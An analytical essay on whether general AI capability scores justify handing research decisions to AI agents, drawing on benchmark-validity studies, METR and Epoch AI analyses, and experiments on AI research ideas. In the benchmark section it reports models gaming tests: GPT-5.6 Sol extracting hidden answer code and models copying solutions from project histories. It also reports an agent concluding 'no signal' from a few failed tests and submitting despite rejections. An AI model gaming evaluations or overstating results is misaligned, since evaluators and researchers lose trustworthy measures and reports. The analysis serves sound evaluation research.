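# Whether general capability evaluations justify delegating research judgment to AI systems

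## What research decisions are, and what it means to hand them over

Scientific research involves deciding which question to study, how to approach it, how to design and run experiments, what the results show, and whether they deserve publication. Until recently, people made all of these decisions. Systems built on large language models (programs that learn from very large bodies of text) now do much of the coding and experimental work in some fields, especially AI research, and they score highly on many tests of knowledge, reasoning and engineering. Some people infer from these scores that such systems can also take over the decisions. This inference may hold better for some decisions than for others, and one project shows how much they differ.

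### A project and its decisions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two papers that were not yet public, then had the papers' authors grade the agents' work. They call this a shadow evaluation. An agent is a model that acts through tools over many steps. These agents used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and ran in OpenClaw, a scaffold (the software that runs an agent, gives it tools and manages its memory). Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on calls to the model, rented graphics processors and access to the open web.

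One of the questions came from Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto and his coauthors. It concerned tabular foundation models, such as TabPFN, which make predictions from tables of data. Their predictions can go wrong when the data they meet in use differ from the examples they started with, a change that statisticians call distribution shift. The task was to design a detector for it. Roughly in order, the decisions were these:

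1. Choosing the question. Nguyen's group did this, and worded the question so that it gave no hint of a promising path.
2. Choosing the approach. The agent drew up hypotheses about signals inside the model that might reveal a shift. Nguyen thought them similar to his group's own first ideas.
3. Designing the experiments. The agent had to pick datasets, statistics to compute and rival methods to compare. It settled on six statistics of its own devising and tested its ideas on small or artificial data.
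4. Running them. Four rented machines crashed again and again because a system directory was missing. The agent found the cause and fixed it.
5. Reading the results. One hypothesis after another failed its test, and the agent concluded that the model's internals offered no useful signal. A later run on a second tabular model seemed to reverse this, until the agent rechecked the statistics and found an error.
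6. Continuing or stopping. The agent committed itself to a paper with a negative result 40 hours sooner than its own plan had foreseen. It declared the work finished with three and a half hours left, received another 24 hours, and ended with 59% of its budget for model calls unspent.
7. Accepting and publishing. Ten rounds of review by AI tools each came back as "Weak Reject", and the agent submitted the paper all the same. Nguyen gave it 1 out of 6, a "Strong Reject". He called the step from a few failed signals to no signals at all "a huge leap".

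Real projects go through such a list more than once, because a bug or an odd result starts a smaller round of guessing and testing within the larger one, as the apparent reversal did here.

### Execution and judgment

Some of these decisions are mostly execution. Once someone has said what to build or run, you can check the remaining choices by seeing whether the program works or the machine runs properly. Other decisions require research judgment, the ability to make research decisions that no rule settles: what to study, how to study it, what evidence to rely on, and when to change course.

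The division between execution and judgment follows one that David Owen of Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, drew from interviews with eight AI researchers and engineers. In *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) broke their work into tasks and rated how easily AI might automate each one. He rated the engineering tasks as easier or unclear, and high-level planning and the analysis of results as harder. The ratings reflect how the work looked to researchers in August 2024, but the tasks have changed less since then than the models have. The last column below adds the division to his ratings.

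| Decision | Nearest task in Owen's workflow | Owen's rating, 2024 | Mostly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | High-level planning | Harder | Judgment |
| Choosing the approach | High-level and detailed planning | Harder to unclear | Judgment |
| Designing the experiment | Detailed planning; writing the first working code | Unclear; easier | Judgment in the plan, execution in the code |
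| Running it | Debugging; monitoring runs; organising large training jobs | Easier; easier; unclear | Execution |
| Reading the result | Analysing results | Harder | Judgment |
| Continuing or stopping | Prioritisation, a part of detailed planning | Unclear | Judgment |
| Accepting and publishing | Communication | None | Execution in the writing, judgment in the verdict |

Six of Owen's eight participants stressed the importance of planning and generating hypotheses, but their descriptions suggest that this work takes few hours. All eight described engineering and debugging as slow. One pointed out that choosing a dull topic at the start limits the value of everything that follows. A laboratory can therefore delegate most of its working hours to AI systems while people keep most of the influence over where the research goes. It can also give up that influence by delegating only a few hours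 of work.

One small project shows a judgment call that went well. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) studied a neural network that plays the board game Othello. Earlier researchers had searched the network for a record of the board and concluded that it held one in a complicated, nonlinear form. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg labelled the pieces "my colour" and "opponent's colour" instead of black and white, and found a record so simple that they could steer the network's behaviour with vector arithmetic. The code for the search is routine under either labelling, but they had no rule to follow in deciding to change the labels. Nanda recalls in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that the bulk of the project took about 20 hours over a weekend.

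A single research task can involve both execution and judgment, though. OpenAI estimated that from August to October 2026, its agents completed 58% of internal analytical tasks and 43% of tasks building research infrastructure without help, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Owen's participants would have guessed the reverse, because they thought analysis was harder. The rate for analysis is probably higher because "analysis" includes a good deal of execution, such as computing a comparison that a researcher has already specified, as well as the much rarer work of deciding what a surprising number means.

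Research judgment also depends on knowing how the work was carried out. In Owen's shorter account of the interviews, *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024), one participant imagines asking an agent to try a method from a paper. If the agent reports failure, the researcher has to tell whether the method is bad or the agent made a mistake, which is hard for someone who wrote none of the code. Another participant held that writing the code oneself, and noticing every choice along the way, is part of doing good research on something new. On that view, handing even the purest engineering to a machine somewhat weakens the researcher's own judgment.

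Skill at one kind of judgment also does not guarantee skill at another. Hall and Myers (2026) report in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* that the newest models produce better study designs in political economy than those in a leading scholar's published work, but mostly fail to pick better questions.

### Benchmarks and general scores

Owen describes a benchmark as a set of reusable problems with a straightforward procedure for scoring the answers. One example is MLE-Bench, which consists of 75 contests from Kaggle, a website for data science competitions. A program scores each entry by the contest's own measure and compares the result with the human leaderboard. The contest's organisers have already chosen the question and what counts as success, but they leave a great deal else for the entrant, human or machine, to decide.

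A general capability evaluation is a test or index meant to show how capable a system is across many tasks. A widely cited example is the time horizon, produced by the research organisation METR. It measures a system's ability by how long the tasks it can complete would take a skilled person. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) objects that these tasks leave out much of what researchers do, such as running five projects at once with no clear criterion of success.

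Scores of this kind matter more because people are already delegating research to AI agents. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) put the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that its agents finish on their own at 46%, up from 23% in March. OpenAI cautions that some of the rise may reflect a change in which tasks researchers choose to hand over, and Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad...* (2026) repeats the caution. Outside the company, nearly 1,000 agents from 35 laboratories produced 936 studies in the twelve weeks up to 12 November, according to the Russian-language report *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026). People set the general directions and the budgets, but the agents formed the hypotheses and designed the experiments, so people had already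 handed over several of the decisions listed above.

### Handing over a decision

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) treats delegation as assigning tasks and also transferring authority, responsibility and accountability. In research, as elsewhere, delegated authority is the right to make a decision that takes effect without someone else having to make it again first.

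Epoch AI's scale for rating over sixty research tasks illustrates the difference between handing over labour and handing over authority. It runs from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where a system does the task from end to end with little or no human involvement. At level 4, the system completes most of the task from a broad request, but a person keeps authority by supervising, correcting and approving the output. The agent in the TabPFN project had far more freedom. For six days it chose and dropped approaches and drew conclusions, and people rarely overruled it, though the human authors set the question and made the final judgment.

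An AI system can also gain authority over a decision without anyone granting it. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 50 professional analysts. The choice was formally theirs, but 86% of the time they chose the option that their AI agent had instructions to favour.

If a system scores high on a general capability evaluation, what can we conclude about how well it would make a particular research decision, and so about whether its decision should stand?

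Whether to delegate research judgment to AI is a separate question from whether AI is useful in research, which has a fairly clear answer in some places. In an internal OpenAI poll that Infobae describes, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the company's latest internal model to having a mid-career human engineer plus a model from 2024. The result strongly suggests that they find the model helpful, but it doesn't show whether any of them would let it decide, without review, which line of work to abandon. Whether AI will one day automate research is also a separate question. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gave March 2028 as the target for an automated AI researcher. Whether or not the company meets it, the target is of very little help to a laboratory deciding what to leave to a present-day model now.

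One of the two ways to get the answer wrong is to give an AI system authority too early. If Nguyen's group had accepted the agent's conclusion, they would have dismissed every signal inside the model based on only six statistics. The agent itself pointed out this weakness in its final self-review. Such mistakes are hard to catch later because an abandoned line of work produces no further results to check.

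The other error is to withhold authority over work that a system can do, and experts are prone to it too. Before the runs, Kirgis and colleagues surveyed twelve of their own coauthors, who work on AI research, evaluation and policy. Nine of the eleven who answered the question expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they could not resolve. The agents completed all of the engineering, and the only technical obstacle they could not overcome was a bug in OpenClaw itself. A laboratory that had relied on the forecast would have kept a researcher at the terminal for the slowest part of the job. The same group's forecasts about the agents' judgment were more accurate. Ten of the twelve expected the agents to take shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid, and the median respondent gave a paper only a 30% chance of a weak accept or better. No single level of trust would have suited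 both the agents' engineering and their judgment.

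## The argument from general capability to research authority

To get from a high general score to the conclusion that an AI system's research decisions should stand, you need three premises:

1. General scores measure a broad ability, and not just skill at the tasks in the tests.
2. That ability includes research judgment, or at least predicts it.
3. Judgment at the predicted level is good enough for the authority that people want to give.

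Each premise can be false while the others are true. A test could measure a real and broad ability that has little to do with choosing experiments. A system could also judge better than most researchers and still be a bad choice for a decision where one mistake wastes a year of work. No test score can establish the last premise, because it depends on the decision and the consequences of a mistake. The other two are about the systems themselves, and there is a good deal of evidence on both.

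Some forecasts depend on a link between general capability and research judgment. The AI Futures Model, which estimates when AI systems will far surpass people, expresses improvement in research taste (the ability to tell, before seeing results, which questions and experiments are worth pursuing) per unit of general capability, as Jaffe and Sherburn explain in *TasteVal* (2026). AI companies appear more cautious. When METR assessed the risks from agents inside four leading companies, it saw no sign that any of them relied on its agents to choose research directions or divide up the budget, as Kanke notes in *rTaste* (2026).

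### What a general score measures

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability its designers intended. MLE-Bench, a set of 75 data science contests, has construct validity as a test of engineering if models score well because they are good at engineering, rather than because they remember winning entries from their training. A test has criterion validity if its scores predict an outcome outside the test that people care about, such as whether a company would use the winning program. Extrapolation means applying a relationship outside the conditions where it was observed, such as taking success in contests with a fixed measure as a sign of success in research where the researcher has to devise the measure.

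*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a systematic review of 445 articles from leading conferences, warns that test tasks weakly linked to the ability they are meant to measure can lead to poorly supported scientific claims and misdirected research. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that researchers usually report a benchmark result as if it were the capability itself.

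The main evidence that general scores measure something broad is that models that score well on one test tend to score well on others. Epoch AI compared how more than a dozen benchmarks rank the same models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means two benchmarks rank the models identically and 0 means their rankings are unrelated. The correlation was nearly as high between benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding (0.68), as between benchmarks from the same category (0.79). Charles Spearman noticed the same pattern in human test results in 1904 and proposed that a single ability, general intelligence or *g*, explained it.

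The Epoch Capabilities Index summarizes this agreement in one number, which Epoch AI calculates from 41 benchmarks. Few models have been tested on all of them, so Epoch estimates each benchmark's difficulty by using models that were also tested on other benchmarks. Models that do well on harder benchmarks get higher values. The scale has no maximum, and its units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In an earlier version with 39 benchmarks, the single number closely reproduced the models' actual scores.

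Another way to look for a general factor is principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation between models. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, this first component accounts for about half of the variation. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found 90% in a smaller set of five benchmarks and 19 models. In human tests, the first component usually accounts for 40 to 60%.

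So the regularity is real, but part of it reflects when the models were released. Almost any recent model beats almost any model from 2020 at almost everything, so benchmarks that cover several years will agree on the ranking even if they measure quite different skills. Epoch AI gives this warning about its own correlations. Krakauer adds that models, unlike people taking a test, are successive products. Developers build each one to improve on the last, train them on overlapping text, and tune them with well-known benchmarks in mind.

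Researchers also disagree on how many factors there are. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, one group found three in 2023 (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), another study found one in the same year, and Epoch AI found two in 2025. The blog attributes the disagreement to changes in the models tested and to benchmark sets that cover too little.

Even a single solid factor could have two different causes, which Epoch AI calls "deep" and "contingent". In the deep case, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so raising it improves the model at everything. In the contingent case, the abilities are separate, and developers work on each separately because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. Epoch AI found one small hint of the contingent case in a second component, of borderline statistical significance,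 that separates Anthropic's Claude models from the rest. Claude models did relatively well at tasks that involve acting through tools and relatively badly at vision and advanced mathematics, which fits what Anthropic had chosen to work on.

If the common factor is deep, research judgment should improve along with everything else. If it is contingent, judgment will improve only as far as developers train for it, and the easiest skills to train are those a program can score.

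The index is also better suited to ranking models than to measuring how much they differ. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares it to IQ, where the statistical model fixes the size of the intervals, so a rise from 115 to 130 need not be the same improvement as a rise from 85 to 100. Epoch AI cautions that a highly specialised model may get a low value despite being very capable in its own field. A laboratory that relied on the index alone might therefore not give such a model work that it does well.

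### Faults in the tests

Some of the tests behind general scores have turned out to be defective. SWE-bench Verified, one of the benchmarks in Epoch's analysis, consists of 500 problems from open-source software projects. The model receives a description of a bug or missing feature and changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the change works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of the 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently. At least 59.4% of them had serious faults in the tests or the description. One test required a specific function name that the description didn't give. These roughly 82 problems alone make up about 16% of the benchmark. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that only 5 to 10% of it was flawed.

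Faults of this kind lower scores, but OpenAI also found one that raises them. Every leading model it tested could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the problem statement for some problems, so the models had evidently been trained on some of them.

OpenAI advised developers to switch to the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the advice. The best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated review flagged 27.4% of the tasks as broken and human engineers flagged 34.1%, and the company settled on an estimate of roughly 30%. If about 70% of the tasks are sound, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed some broken ones. A model could pass some of these with an incomplete fix because their tests did not check the whole requested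 feature. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

Time horizons run into trouble over cheating. METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks, which take people anywhere from a few minutes to a day, and works out the length of task that the model completes half of the time, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains. When METR (2026) tried this with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than with any other public model it had run on the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The result depends almost entirely on what METR does with such attempts:

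| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR regards none of these as a robust measurement, and it isn't clear which row matters most for deciding about research authority. Finding the hidden answers takes some skill, but few laboratories would want a model that does this to decide which results to believe. METR relied instead on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, which suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, and concluded that it would not enable fully automated AI research and development. General scores were useful there as a rough guide to how the model compared with its contemporaries.

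A test can also work as designed and still predict little about real use, which is a failure of criterion validity. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of software projects in SWE-bench Verified, who decide which changes enter the shared code, reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing who or what had written them. They would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that had passed the automatic tests, even after METR adjusted for the maintainers' own inconsistency. METR made this adjustment because the maintainers accepted only 68% of a set of human patches that the projects had already adopted. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower by the maintainers' standard than by the automatic one. The maintainers rejected patches for being badly written, breaking other code, or failing to fix the problem.

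METR interprets this result cautiously. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and the models had a single attempt, while a human developer would normally revise after comments. With better instructions, the same models might have done much better. The comparison still shows that a model's score alone doesn't establish how useful it is, even for fixing bugs, which is a far better defined job than research.

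Averaging dozens of benchmarks into one index tends to cancel out their unrelated faults, but not the faults they share. If test problems from many benchmarks have leaked into training data, scores rise on all of them, and automatic scoring leaves out much the same qualities wherever it is used. General scores therefore support the first premise fairly well as a rough ordering of models over several years, but much less well as a measure of how far one current model is ahead of another.

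### From general ability to research judgment

People build benchmarks from tasks they know how to score, but research judgment is needed most where scoring is hard. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, finds the largest group of benchmarks in machine learning engineering, where a program can check the result. No program can check whether an idea is novel or interesting, so benchmarks for generating ideas rely on human ratings, other language models as judges, or overlap with the published literature. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2025) also criticizes tests of research agents for putting too much weight on engineering. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) notes that the tests leave out ambiguous objectives, longer time horizons, coordination across projects and messier feedback. It concludes that raw scores may show that automation is getting closer but not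 how far off it is.

A general factor drawn from such tests describes what scoreable tasks have in common. That may well include some judgment, since choosing a promising approach to a Kaggle contest requires it. But a model could improve at every task in the index without getting better at judging which questions deserve a year's work, and the index would not reveal this. Few tests measure that judgment directly, and at least one has discouraging results. Kanke reports that on a benchmark called TASTE, automated judges matched experts' preferences between research ideas little better than chance.

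An agent can also do well on each step of a project and still often fail the whole project. Suppose a project has five steps and an agent gets each one right 90% of the time. If the errors are independent and nobody fixes them, the agent gets the whole project right 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% of the time. That figure rises to 90% if the agent always fails either all five steps of a project or none, and falls to 50% if it never fails more than one step in the same project. An agent that notices and corrects its mistakes can do better than all of these figures, but noticing them requires judgment.

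*EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu et al., 2025) compared how well AI agents performed individual parts of an experiment with how often they completed a whole one correctly. Its 461 tasks came from 51 papers presented at two major AI conferences in 2024. An agent received the research question, an outline of the method and incomplete code, and had to design the experiment, write the missing code, run it and draw a conclusion. A language model then compared each part with the original paper, and a separate program checked whether the code ran. The better agents scored 20 to 35% on individual aspects, such as the design or the code, but they produced a complete experiment that ran and was correct in every part in only 0.5% of cases.

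The scores for individual aspects are average shares of the criteria met, so you can't multiply them together as in the five-step example. The models are also old. The best result came from OpenAI's o3-mini, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was among the others, so the 0.5% is no guide to what current systems can do. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested in 2026 were much better at the individual parts of research and completed all the engineering in two projects, but the original authors rejected the resulting papers as a whole.

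The last difficulty concerns comparisons among the best models. Suppose that, across all language models old and new, general scores correlate with research judgment at r = 0.8. Let u be the spread (standard deviation) of general scores among the leading models, divided by the spread among all models. The leaders are close together, so say that u is 0.25. Then the correlation to expect among the leaders alone is

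r' = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²) = 0.20 / √0.40 ≈ 0.32.

The numbers are illustrative, not measured. Statisticians call the effect range restriction. Across all models, general scores account for r², or 0.64, of the variance in judgment, and other factors account for the remaining 0.36. Among the leaders, the standard deviation of general scores is only a quarter as large, so their contribution falls to a sixteenth of 0.64, or 0.04, while the other 0.36 is unchanged. General scores now account for 0.04 out of 0.40, or a tenth of the variance, and the correlation is the square root of a tenth, about 0.32. If u, the ratio of the two standard deviations, were 0.5, the correlation would be 0.55, and if u were 0.1, it would be 0.13. The calculation assumes that an extra point of general score goes with the same gain in judgment among the leaders as elsewhere, and that models scatter around the trend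 by the same amount.

A laboratory that chooses between this month's top models by index value may therefore learn little about which has better judgment. It can still be fairly confident that this year's models have better judgment than those of three years ago, because that comparison covers the full range of index values.

Benchmark data show a similar drop, though on very little evidence. Krakauer calculated the average correlation between four benchmarks in successive generations of models. It was 0.90 for models from March 2023 to March 2024 and 0.43 for those released from September 2024 onwards. He suggests that models have begun to specialise, for instance in long chains of reasoning rather than broad recall. Range restriction or chance could also explain the drop, since the newest group contained only four models.

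### Evidence for the inference

General gains have nevertheless carried over to tasks that nobody had trained for. Epoch AI notes that the first powerful language models beat specialised systems at many language tasks after being trained only to predict the next word of ordinary web text. In 2023, researchers argued that GPT-4 could solve novel problems in mathematics, coding, medicine and law, and took this as a sign of general intelligence. François Chollet had already objected to this type of argument on the grounds that developers can produce skill with enough training data, even if the system has no general ability to reason. To settle the matter, Epoch AI proposes finding a benchmark that measures something unusual, with problems that no model has seen, and checking whether it correlates with the general factor.

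Jaffe and Sherburn's TasteVal comes close to such a test. They wrote eight new AI research tasks and kept them secret. The model under test proposes an experiment, a fixed coding agent writes all the code and runs it, and the model reads the results and proposes the next experiment, with up to 40 hours on one graphics processor. Jaffe and Sherburn also had 24 human experts work under the same conditions, at least two to a task, and took the best attempt on each task as the baseline. A model that matches the baseline score in half the computing time the expert used gets a multiplier of 2.

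Claude Opus 5.5 got a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it was better than the best human attempts at this part of research judgment. Across the leading models from GPT-4 onwards, the multiplier rises steadily with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Jaffe and Sherburn think that AI companies may not yet be training for experimental taste directly. If they are right, taste has improved as a by-product of general progress, which is what someone who accepts the second premise would expect.

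It has also improved faster than earlier data suggested it would. Until December 2025 the multiplier doubled with every 15.7-point rise in the index, and since then it has doubled with every 4.6. A ten-point rise therefore corresponded to a multiplier about 1.6 times as high before the change and about 4.5 times as high after it. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their newer rate into the AI Futures Model, its median date for AI that far surpasses people moved from mid-2030 to late 2028, though they call this a naive extrapolation and not a forecast. Most respondents to Kirgis and colleagues' survey also underestimated the agents on engineering, expecting them to get stuck. Anyone who rejects the inference because current models fall short will probably have to revisit that decision within months.

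The same change of pace makes it hard to infer a level of judgment from the index. The slope of the relationship between the two more than tripled at a point nobody could have predicted, and it could flatten again. The acceleration also depends on the choice of measure. It disappears if you ignore computing time and compare only the quality of the models' final results with the expert's. By that measure, performance has doubled about every 14.6 months throughout.

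TasteVal is also subject to the selection problem. Jaffe and Sherburn chose the research problems and made the tasks easy to score, so they did not test whether a model can pick a problem worth solving. When they hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Claude Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.057 for the older Claude Opus 4.5. With so few tasks, neither drop is statistically significant, and the human experts never attempted the harder version, so these figures may understate how well the models compare with people. Still, the best estimate is that hiding the scoring method roughly halves the multiplier. Since both models lost a similar proportion, general progress may improve judgment on ill-defined problems about as fast as it improves performance on clearly scored ones, though from a lower starting point.

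A less structured test gives weaker support. Kanke had six recent models read a new paper, propose five follow-up experiments and rank them. The models' first choice was the most valued experiment more often than a random pick would be, but Kanke could not show that it was a better choice than the experiment the model had written down first. As of October 2026, the second premise is well supported for designing experiments on a set problem with a clear measure of success, but much less well supported for deciding what to work on.

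### The comparison with human credentials

Universities and companies give people research posts based on degrees, grades and references. Few of these directly test whether someone will choose good questions or know when to abandon a project. If such credentials are enough for people, it may seem unfair to require more of an AI system that outscores most of those people on their own exams.

Some statistics support the objection. In people, *g* strongly predicts job performance across many occupations, as Krakauer notes in his review of the psychological literature, even though it typically accounts for only 40 to 60% of the variation in test scores. The first component in his AI data accounts for more than that.

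Employers who trust human credentials rely on a century of evidence about which abilities tend to occur together in people. Psychologists have repeatedly compared test results with later performance, and independently built sets of tests give measures of *g* that correlate above 0.95. Most of what employers know is less formal, such as that someone who can design a good machine learning experiment will nearly always know that a single good run may be a fluke. In the TasteVal transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human researchers measured the variation between runs in their first experiment and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, although its multiplier was about 1.7. An employer would not think to check whether a person with that score repeated experiments.

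Models can also have one ability without another that usually accompanies it in people. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports from AI companies' own documents that models generally outperform people on optimisation problems that the people had 8 to 40 hours to work on, yet have low pass rates on complex debugging. A person that good at optimising code would usually be at least competent at debugging it.

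Human abilities are uneven too, and people are quickly gaining experience with models, and that experience will count for more over time. But companies replace their models every few months. A laboratory that has just learned one model's weak points may find that its successor has different ones, whereas a department that has supervised doctoral students for thirty years can expect the next student to be much like the others.

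Credentials don't bring much authority at first. A new doctoral student with excellent grades usually gets a supervisor and a modest project, and the supervisor sees how that project goes before letting the student choose the next one.

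## Creativity: whether AI systems produce research ideas that are new and good

Letting an AI system choose the next research project only makes sense if the system has ideas worth pursuing. Philosophers and psychologists usually define creativity as producing ideas that are new and valuable. A plan to repeat a famous experiment may be valuable, but it isn't creative because it isn't new. Training a network on shuffled phone numbers also fails to meet the definition, since the idea is probably new but has no clear value.

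### Kinds of new ideas

The philosopher Margaret Boden, who wrote about creativity in people and computers, distinguished ideas that are new to whoever has them from ideas that nobody has had. She also described three ways of arriving at a new idea: combining familiar ideas, exploring what a field's rules already allow, and transforming the rules so that previously impossible ideas become possible.

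In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 looked for ways to speed up the training of a small language model. It suggested mixing a little information from the previous two or three words into each word's representation before every attention layer, the part of the network that relates words to one another. The idea wasn't new to the world, because it closely resembled the "canon layer" in a paper that had come out within the previous three months. It is harder to say whether the idea was new to the model, which had no search tool but whose training text may have contained an earlier account of it.

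The suggestion combines two familiar things, attention and the blending of neighbouring words, and explores what the standard architecture permits, but it doesn't transform anything. The 2017 proposal to build translation systems from attention alone, without the recurrent networks then in common use, comes closer to transformation, though you could also call it a clever combination. *IDEAFix* (2026), a study of prompts meant to make models more original, suggests that models are good at recombining existing knowledge but less capable of transformative ideas. That claim is hard to test because the boundary between combination and transformation is so blurry. It is easier to check whether an idea already exists in print, and you can find out whether it works by trying it.

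### Ideas before and after execution

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, compared research ideas from the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model, with ideas from experts. Each of 49 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, wrote one proposal for a new way of prompting language models. For each of seven topics, the model looked up related papers, generated 4,000 short ideas and ranked the distinct ones in a tournament of pairwise comparisons. Software then put every proposal into the same style, and 79 experts wrote 298 reviews without knowing which proposals came from people.

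The reviewers gave the model's ideas an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the experts' ideas 4.84. This difference was statistically significant whether Si and colleagues treated each review, each idea or each reviewer as one data point. The overall scores were much closer, at 4.85 and 4.68, and that difference was not statistically significant. When Si picked the best of the model's ideas himself, instead of relying on the model's ranking, the overall score rose to 5.34, so the model had evidently produced some better ideas than the ones it ranked highest.

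The experts may not have submitted their best ideas. Thirty-seven of them came up with their idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it in only the top 43% of their own past ideas. When Si and colleagues split the reviewers into two groups and compared how each sorted the best ideas from the worst, the groups agreed only 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Overall scores correlated strongly with novelty (r = 0.725) and hardly at all with feasibility (r = 0.097), so ideas that seemed novel tended to score well even if they would be hard to carry out.

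*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested ideas from the first study by having 43 researchers carry them out. Each researcher received one idea at random, without being told its source. Twenty-four ideas came from the model and 19 from experts. The researchers could adjust details such as datasets but had to keep the proposed method. They each spent 103 hours on average and wrote a short paper, and 58 experts then reviewed the results blind.

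| Average score out of 10 | Experts' ideas, before | Experts' ideas, after | Model's ideas, before | Model's ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the experts' ideas on all four measures, which erased the model's advantage. The experts' ideas came out ahead, but with only 43 projects, none of their leads is statistically significant when each idea counts once. The study therefore shows that the model's ideas had looked better than they were, but not that the experts' ideas were better.

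Poor execution probably isn't the explanation. People working on the model's ideas spent less time on them (94 hours against 113), but reviewers gave both groups nearly the same marks for code quality and for faithfulness to the original idea. In six projects, the researchers used automatic scoring instead of the expensive human-rater study the model had proposed, but excluding those six did not change the conclusions. The biggest change was in the information reviewers had. Many had assumed beforehand that the method would work, but afterwards they could see weak results, missing comparisons and high computing costs.

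Scores before and after execution were weakly correlated in most cases, and moderately negatively correlated for the excitement of the model's ideas. An expert's enthusiasm for an untested idea is therefore poor evidence that the idea is good. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now more than two years old, so the size of the drop is little evidence about current models, but newer models don't remove the difficulty human reviewers had in judging ideas before they are tested.

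In the 2026 work, Si and colleagues replaced the human researchers with software that turned each idea into code, ran it and returned a score. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 proposed ideas in batches, using the scores from earlier batches to propose new ones. On the first problem, improving how a small model learns mathematical reasoning, this search raised accuracy from the standard method's 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the 68.8% of the best student in a Stanford graduate course. On the second, training a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible, it cut the time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, but the human record on a public leaderboard was 2.1 minutes.

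The winning idea on the mathematics problem was valuable but not very new. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found that the training method worked better with two of its refinements removed, then tuned the settings. As Si and colleagues mention, similar searches have produced more efficient algorithms for matrix multiplication, where a program can check each answer. When testing an idea takes few resources and the score is reliable, a laboratory can let a model propose ideas freely and discard those that fail. Much research meets neither condition, so people have looked for other ways to tell whether a model's ideas are good.

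### Comparing models with a research community

One way to test AI systems' research ideas is to see whether models propose what researchers go on to do. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents the literature of four fields up to the end of 2025 and had them write research proposals from it. The fields were machine learning systems, code generation, world models (networks that predict how an environment will change) and automated research. The study compared more than 90,000 proposals from six models with 11,566 papers that appeared between January and August 2026.

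Each agent had 20 steps to search the literature, read abstracts, draft a proposal and submit it. Some agents were told only their field, some received a topic, some received a map of the field's popular subjects, and some received a topic and could read other agents' proposals.

The citation measure tests whether proposals build on the same earlier work as the human papers. It matches each proposal to the human paper with the most similar reference list, where similarity is the number of sources the two share divided by the number that appear in either list. It then matches each human paper to its nearest proposal, and combines the average similarities from the two directions so that a high score requires both to be high. A group of agents that all wrote on one popular subject would do well in the first direction and badly in the second.

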